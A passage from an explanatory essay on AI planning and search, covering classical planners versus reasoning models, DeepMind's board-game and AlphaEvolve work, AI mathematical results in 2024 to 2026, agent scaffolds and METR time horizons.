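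GPT-5's draw with LAMA is less impressive when the results are broken down by domain. The draw depended on Spanner, in which an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate, and Childsnack, in which an agent makes sandwiches for children with allergies. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 tasks in these two domains, and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA led by 171 tasks to 122. Its lead was largest in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide scientific work on another planet.

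A person can see that repeating a short routine will solve most Spanner and Childsnack tasks, but general-purpose planners often search instead. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks and 7 of the disguised versions, while the planner LAMA solved 21 of each. Language models may therefore do best where recognising a pattern can replace search.

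Still, some of the language models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. To complete a 500-step plan half the time, a model would need a 99.86% chance of getting each step right, assuming errors are independent. o1-preview's score on the larger Blocksworld problems corresponds to about 95% per step, if a typical plan took 30 steps. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests how much more reliable the models became in about a year.

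### How the argument stands now

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer holds if it includes reasoning models. A single network with no outside critic solved 68% of a demanding set of new tasks and 64% of the disguised ones, in which every name is a random string. It can't have memorised plans for tasks that didn't exist when it was trained, and general knowledge about sandwiches or elevators doesn't help with the disguised tasks.

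The claim is more defensible as a judgement about the models of early 2024, which had little or no reasoning training. Read that way, it supports the camp's middle claim, that general intelligence needs trained deliberation. Developers also use automatic checks similar to LLM-Modulo's critics when they train reasoning models, and Kambhampati and colleagues had suggested training language models on plans that passed the critics' checks.

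Despite the new scores, a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the standard tasks, and a user would need a checker to know which ones. LAMA either returns a correct plan or returns nothing. For a spacecraft or a power station, this difference could matter more than the total number of tasks solved. It is a good reason to keep a separate verifier, but it doesn't show that the system needs a separate planner.

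The classical programs are also still cheaper to run, although the gap has changed. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents a task across both versions, whereas o1-preview cost 42 cents a task on much smaller problems. But Corrêa and colleagues pointed out that DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics memory, while LAMA runs with 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

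Some researchers also object to treating a chain of thought as the model's planning process. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that doing so can give people a false sense of what a model can do, and that there are better explanations for why the extra tokens help. A validator tests only the final plan, so the scores don't depend on this dispute, but they also can't show whether the models are searching.

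### Weaknesses that remain in smaller models

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld while keeping the problems the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to try, but it increasingly wrote actions that were badly formed or that the rules didn't allow.

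Their result is a reason not to generalise from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose performance dropped very little when the names changed. A system might send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a classical planner, but how hard a problem is for the planner doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for the model. Debnath and colleagues found that dividing the problems well depended more on the particular model's record of successes and failures than on which measure of problem structure they used.

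In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that planning draws on two separate abilities. The first, which they call operational reasoning, is working out whether an action is allowed and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, is reasoning about the whole space of possible states. It includes judging whether any sequence of actions could make a fact true, and finding landmarks, the facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the earlier example, one landmark is that the orange block is clear, because the hand can't pick it up until nothing is on top of it.

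They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions and compared several statistical accounts of the answers. In the one they preferred, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a chance for each ability:

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's demands, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the second probability is 0.2, for example, raising the first from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the overall chance only from 14% to 19%.

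Larger models and models with longer chains of thought had more of the first ability but hardly more of the second. This is the best evidence here for the narrow claim that AGI needs explicit search over a world model, because search programs are good at this kind of exploration. It also fits o1-preview's difficulty with impossible goals, since recognising that a goal is impossible requires ruling out every plan.

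However, adding a simple kind of explicit search didn't improve overall accuracy over an ordinary chain of thought for seven of the eight models that could use it. Software let each model keep files listing the states it still had to explore, those it had visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers, but the model still had to carry out the search itself. A program that handled the search might have done better. The team also didn't test any leading closed model, and a weakness in a model with 27 billion parameters may not exist in a much larger one.

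### DeepMind's tests with board games

In formal planning, someone supplies the world model. Google DeepMind has used board games to study networks that have to learn or write their own, and to compare players with and without search.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the chess program Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. The training positions came from millions of human games. To play, the network scored every legal move once and picked the one with the highest score, without searching through the opponent's possible replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people.

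The network did not search during play, but Stockfish had used search to produce its training data. The study therefore shows that a network can gain much of the benefit of search during training, at least for one game. Lacking a plan had little effect on the network's estimate of any single move, but it caused problems over a sequence of moves. In a completely won position, many moves looked almost equally good, and the network could play one after another without finishing the game.

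A second study, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), by Schultz and colleagues, comes closer to a fair test of search. They trained a language model on text records of chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. It learned to keep track of the board and to estimate the value of each legal move. They then added search in two ways:

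- In external search, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search. The language model supplied the legal moves, the resulting positions and their values, so the search needed no game engine.
- In internal search, the model learned from written-out search trees. It then wrote a tree of its own as text before choosing a move, with no outside program.

Both methods made the model stronger than it was without search. With external search, it played chess at grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than a conventional chess program, much as Hassabis had predicted for a system with a good world model. The success of internal search weakens the narrow claim, because it shows that the same network can learn to plan in the text it writes, without a separate planner. However, board games suit both methods well, and the model had trained on a huge number of games.

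In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues had a general-purpose language model write the world model. Given a description of a game and some sample play, it wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, computed the next position and kept score. If the program's output didn't match the sample play, the language model tried to correct the program. Tree search then used the finished program to choose moves. The games included card games and others with hidden information, as well as some that the researchers had invented for the study.

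This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nearly all the games. Of the three studies, this one gives the clearest support for adding a planner to a general language model, because the opponent was a reasoning model that could already deliberate before each move. Part of the advantage probably came from the code, which applies a rule the same way every time, while a model reasoning in text can lose track of the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also now well behind the frontier, and a newer model playing directly might narrow the gap, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in formal planning.

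The code study makes it harder to separate a language model from its additions, because the language model wrote the separate world model. With the right tools, it could probably write the search program too. The whole system would then count as "a language model alone" in the loosest sense of the phrase, which includes an agent scaffold.

### Looking ahead inside the network

If a network plans internally, its calculations should contain information about future steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) looks for this information in the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, with the program's tree search switched off.

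They replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a slightly different position and measured how much its choice of move changed. In tactical puzzles, the choice often depended heavily on the information stored for the square to which the player would move on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. A simple classifier could also predict that later move from the network's internal activity. The network was therefore computing a short line of play, although nobody had programmed it to. The evidence covers puzzles with a forced sequence of moves and only a few moves of look-ahead, so it doesn't show that the network searches widely.

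Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a comparable case in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

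The model had picked an end point and chosen the earlier words to reach it. This contradicts the idea that a network trained to predict the next token can only plan one token ahead. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, far less than the four-year degree Hassabis used as his example of long-term planning.

A model may also hold useful information that doesn't reach its answer. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activity to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. Better training might therefore improve their planning without a new component, although 66% is too low to suggest that the models already contain a complete planner.

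### A theorem about general agents

These experiments examine particular networks, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more general result in *General agents need world models* (2025). They showed that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

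The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will try it 100 times. An outsider asks the agent to choose between the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times and the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. A capable agent will pick the second goal when $k$ is 20 and the first when $k$ is 90. It should switch near 70, and the switching point reveals its estimate of how likely the door is to open. By repeating this for every state and action, the outsider can reconstruct the agent's predictions. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent is more capable and can handle longer goals.

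The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the rules stay fixed and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent's success rate is close enough to the best possible across the whole family of goals. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't have to learn a world model. Several of these conditions don't hold in real environments, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any existing language model is capable enough to meet the success-rate condition.

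If the theorem's assumptions hold approximately, it supports Hassabis and Legg's view that world models are important, but not their view that one needs to be added. The world model could be spread through the weights of a single network, and an agent that has one doesn't necessarily use it for tree search. The theorem is equally compatible with a language model that acquires its world model through more training, as Noam Brown expects.

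### Generated worlds for training agents

Google DeepMind is also building world models that agents can practise in. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or a program can explore in real time. DeepMind gave its game-playing agent SIMA goals to reach in these worlds, and later reported that the next version, SIMA 2, could improve by practising in them. This is progress at carrying out tasks in simulated worlds, which depends on seeing and steering as well as planning. Neither demonstration isolated planning, for instance by comparing how the same agent handled unfamiliar long tasks before and after training in Genie's worlds.

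## Does search take language models beyond their training data?

In October 2023, Legg told Patel that he didn't expect AI systems to "truly step beyond their training data" until they included powerful search. He was thinking of options that look unlikely but turn out to be very good, as Move 37 did. A model that imitates human writing rarely produces such options, and when it does, it has no obvious way to distinguish them from unlikely options that are bad, which are far more common. On this account, a creative system has to work through many possibilities and test them to find what Legg called "hidden gems".

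Mathematics is a good test of his prediction because an open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, and a proof is either valid or not. The prediction would fail if a language model produced something new without search, so the result depends largely on how broadly one defines "new" and "search".

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Two months after Legg's interview, Google DeepMind published a system that worked much as he had described. FunSearch combined a small language model, trained only on code, with a program that scored its suggestions. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. The grid has three positions along each axis and can have any number of dimensions. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The language model wrote a short function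 that ranked the grid's points, and an ordinary program used the ranking to build the set.

AlphaEvolve, which the laboratory announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to much longer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that starts with two things from the user. One is an initial program, which can be crude. The other is an evaluator, a function that tests any program and returns one or more scores. Each round then has four steps:

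1. Select: the system draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Propose: a language model reads these programs and their scores, and writes changes to the selected program.
3. Evaluate: the evaluator runs the new version. It can begin with easy tests, so that it wastes little time on failures.
4. Store: promising programs enter the database with their scores, and later rounds can build on them.

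The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Google used Gemini 2.0 Flash to propose many changes quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to propose fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery took 15 successive changes to the initial program. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model would suggest each useful change once in 100 tries. The chance of making all 15 in a single attempt would be 1 in $10^{30}$. But if the evaluator detects each improvement as it appears, the search needs about 100 tries per change, or 1,500 in total. A search can therefore reach a program that the model would practically never write in one go, provided that the score rises a little with each step in the right direction.

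The discovery was a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the matrices because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, and divide the blocks in the same way. For matrices with $n$ rows, the number of multiplications grows roughly as

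$$n^{\log_4 48}\approx n^{2.792}\quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{\log_4 49}\approx n^{2.807}$$

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these can't be applied to blocks. Theorists also knew of methods with much lower exponents, though these are faster only for impractically large matrices.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some of the gains were tiny. In one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In another problem, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the record. At Google, a new scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of the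 company's computing resources, and a faster piece of code it found cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

On many of the mathematical problems, the language model wrote ordinary code to search for the answer instead of searching for it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far.

### How much of the gain came from search?

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see how much each mattered. Without evolution, the language model received the same initial program every time, so its attempts couldn't build on one another. With the same computing budget, this version did worse on both tasks they tested, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. In a similar experiment with FunSearch, evolution was also one of the most important parts, along with the fixed, human-written portion of the program.

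This comes closer to a fair test of search than anything in R1's results, because it holds the computing budget constant. However, it compares search with a series of unconnected suggestions. A long chain of thought, in which a model can also learn from its failed attempts, would have been a stronger alternative.

The quality of the model also mattered, as AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch had needed millions and didn't benefit from larger models. This fits Hassabis's claim that a better model makes search more efficient, although AlphaEvolve also gave its models more information and let them change more of the code. A strong proprietary model may not be essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five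 of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve is good evidence for part of Legg's prediction. With search, language models found results that weren't in their training data, and the same models did worse without it. But the evidence covers only problems that a computer can score automatically, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of scope. People also had to decide what to score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide the system towards valid solutions.

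### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

Most mathematical problems require a proof, and there is no obvious way to score a half-finished one. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to prove six results worth seven points each. Google DeepMind entered the contest in two consecutive years with very different systems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems by hand into formal languages. AlphaProof used tree search to look for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts only valid steps. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated variations on it and trained on those during the contest to help it solve the original. For geometry, AlphaGeometry 2's language model suggested extra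 points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think both read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI did the same, without tools or internet access. Each model solved five problems and reached the gold-medal standard. The contest's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work.

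| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Time | From 19 seconds to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Language | Formal, after human translation | English | English |
| Kind of search | Tree search over proof steps; symbolic deduction | Several lines of thought in parallel | Long reasoning with extra test-time compute |

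This change poses a problem for the narrow claim. Reasoning models scored higher and took less time without a formal world model, even though formal mathematics should favour explicit search more than almost any other subject, since it has exact rules and a perfect verifier.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the problems were different and neither company disclosed how much computation it used. Deep Think's parallel lines of thought are also search in the broad sense, and they fit the middle claim, which accepts deliberation in any form. Google had also trained Deep Think partly on theorem-proving data, some of which may have come from systems that search.

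AlphaProof still had one clear advantage, because nobody needed to check its proofs, while the English proofs needed expert graders. This advantage is small for six contest problems but large for hundreds of research papers.

### A controlled test on open problems

Someone has already solved every Olympiad problem before the contest begins. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder test in September. It consists of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August, from a catalogue of questions that Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue, chose conjectures that he considered important and difficult. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean.

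*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark that addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI's achievements in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at every conjecture in the benchmark, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

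Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

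Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run as well. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so Epoch calculated its costs at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so the solution had cost $405, which was over the limit, and Epoch didn't count it.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best previous construction, the largest member was about 0.22 of $2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if $n$ is large enough. Its proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices, but doesn't establish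 how large $n$ has to be.

For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists. Astra proved in all six attempts that it can't. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions contained three distinct arguments. Such reliable success doesn't fit neatly with Legg's picture of a rare idea that only an extensive search can find. But each attempt took 5 to 19 hours, long enough to try many ideas and discard most of them, so the successful idea may well have been improbable at the start of each run.

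Astra, not Epoch's software, decided what to try next. The software gave it a command line, Lean, a computer algebra system, notes, copies of 476,000 mathematics papers and the ability to start helpers. No separate planner chose between branches, which is evidence against the narrow claim, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra to rule out some kind of search inside the model service. Astra still had a verifier, since it could use Lean to check each part of an argument before going on.

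Running the model more times had limited value. Epoch made 172 attempts in total at 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the benchmark may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

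### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution in 63% of the families and a solution to special cases in another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems. The true rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

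The largest claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each took about three hours of computing on average, at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and conclude that the model didn't use the swarms of 10,000 agents that had worked on earlier results.

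So the average result doesn't seem to have needed an enormous search. It is harder to tell what the model did in those three hours, because OpenAI released summaries of its attempts for only ten of the families. The model could have followed one long line of thought or compared many parallel attempts.

Leech and colleagues also counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 families. The rest are mostly proofs of general statements, which AlphaEvolve can't easily handle because its method needs a score that improves gradually. The new model had to evaluate for itself which unfinished arguments were promising, whereas AlphaGo used a value network to evaluate board positions.

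### What has been verified?

The manuscripts needed corrections almost at once. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. The others rely on human checking, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors.

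Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed this out about an earlier set of OpenAI results. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet checked whether the formal statements matched the original problems for the new manuscripts.

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, had a different kind of mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

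*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 Erdős conjectures by 29 October, and it attributes many of the solutions to OpenAI's release. Epoch lists outside solutions for context and doesn't score them, so the 17 aren't comparable with Astra's two. But they show how quickly the September result became a poor guide to what AI could do.

Two later announcements concern Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of the prize problem. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint, *AI has proved that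 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid. They don't yet understand the argument. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, the result doesn't show what the model could have done by itself.

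If these results hold, they support the loosest version of Legg's prediction but not the strictest. The systems that produced them deliberate at length, and many also use a formal checker, so they all do some generating and testing. No public evidence shows that they needed a tree search like AlphaGo's.

### Do the systems only recombine known ideas?

A sceptic could accept every proof and still argue that the systems have not gone beyond their training data, because they only combine published techniques in an order nobody had tried. Legg's own standard allows this objection, since he told Patel that a truly creative result is "not just a blending of existing things".

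In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Retrieval can't explain how Astra solved five conjectures for Epoch, because nobody had a proof of any of them in August 2026.

Recombination is harder to rule out. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, and that a small adjustment that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. They think experts will need time to decide which of Astra's ideas are new. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s.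 He guessed that a solution to the other half of the problem, for which no such groundwork exists, was still far off.

Other results connect subjects that had little to do with each other. OpenAI's May 2026 disproof used tools from advanced number theory to answer a question about distances between points on a plane. TensorFeed, an AI news site, argued that a system trained narrowly on either subject would have had no reason to make the connection. Mathematicians value such connections highly, even though one could also call them recombination. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

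The best reply to the objection is that it would also rule out most human mathematics, which combines known techniques too, and Move 37, which was a legal move in a game whose rules everyone knew. A better test of a new idea is whether other people can use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credited OpenAI's manuscripts with "clever new ideas" and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood them would put them to new uses. This was a prediction, since he wrote it within days of the release, when hardly anyone had absorbed the papers.

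Some early signs point the same way. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, and OpenAI claimed to have found the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, 2.25. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). A framework that solves several problems is more than a lucky combination. The main claims have Lean proofs, but Root.cz found no record of a full review by human mathematicians.

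### The Einstein test

In all these cases, a person had already written down the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, a point Hassabis had also made to Patel in 2024. Hassabis has proposed a test that would come closer to measuring this ability. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery.

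Reports give two versions of the test. In one, the model's knowledge ends in 1911 and it has to produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In the other, its knowledge ends in 1901 and it has to match Einstein's 1905 papers, which included special relativity and the proposal that light comes in discrete packets.

The 1911 version gives the model much more to work with. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. A model that got from there to general relativity would have made one of the greatest discoveries in physics largely by combining known ideas, which is another reason not to dismiss recombination. The 1901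 version might even be harder than what Einstein did, because his paper on light drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, which a model with a 1901 cutoff wouldn't have.

Passing either version would be strong evidence that a system can form a new theory, provided that the people running the test didn't help. A prompt asking for a geometric theory of gravity would give away the central idea. The judges also know the right answer, and could pick it out of 1,000 wrong theories that the model ranked equally high. A fair test would count only the theory that the model ranked first. The model would have some evidence to use, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, a difference that general relativity accounts for.

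The test would distinguish the narrow claim from the middle one only if someone ran it both with and without explicit search. But if a reasoning model passed without a separate planner, it would be very hard to argue that scientific creativity requires one.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from before 1911. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a family of small language models, Ranke-4B, on historical text with several cutoff dates. The earliest cutoff is 1913, which is too late for either version of the test. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens, roughly 1/185 of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the base model for R1. If a model trained on so little text failed the Einstein test, it might lack creativity, or it might just have had too little data to learn to reason well about anything.

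## What do agent scaffolds show about long tasks?

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AI systems could plan only over short periods. Long tasks, such as the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra worked on for hours, are a natural way to test for this limit. They also raise again the question of what counts as a language model alone, since no model can do such work without some software around it.

### One task, step by step

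Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The model and the scaffold typically divide the work as follows.

| Stage | The model | The scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal | Works out what a correct bill would look like | Puts the request and a list of tools into the model's input |
| Plan | Writes a list: reproduce the error, find the cause, fix it, test it | Keeps the list in the input |
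| Call a tool | Writes a command that searches the code for "tax" | Runs the command |
| Read the result | Notices that the shop calculates tax before subtracting the discount | Adds the command's output to the input |
| Revise | Swaps the two calculations, sees a refund test fail and adds refunds to the plan | Saves the edited file and runs the tests |
| Shorten the context | Summarises what it has learned | Detects that the input is nearly full and replaces old text with the summary |
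| Hand over work | Writes instructions for a helper to check the invoices | Starts another copy of the model and returns its report |
| Check and stop | Reads the test results and declares the task finished | Ends the loop, or cuts it off when time or money runs out |

This scaffold has no step that determines which command is best or predicts what an edit will do. Other scaffolds do more. They may run ten attempts and keep the one that passes the most tests, or send each plan to outside critics, as LLM-Modulo does.

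A language model in an agent scaffold doesn't have to predict the result of every action. When it works on code, it can make an edit, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail. Running the real code replaces the world model that a planner would use to predict results. This works when feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to reverse, so it wouldn't help someone choose a university degree.

### Why long tasks are hard

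If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, their success rates fall to 0.004% and 37%.

The number of steps that an agent can complete half the time is

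$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long, so a small gain on a test of single steps can become a large gain on long tasks.

An agent can get the same benefit by repairing its mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent notices and fixes before they do any damage. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, its chance of success is

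$$\big(1-q(1-r)\big)^n$$

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs half its errors completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

An agent can repair an error only if it recognises it, which GPT-4 could not do reliably in Kambhampati's colouring experiment. A failed software test is much harder to misjudge. Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The formula also treats errors as independent, but one wrong assumption at the start can make every later step wrong.

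### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

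$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

GPT-5's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. METR originally put it at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the horizon would be about 9 minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks.

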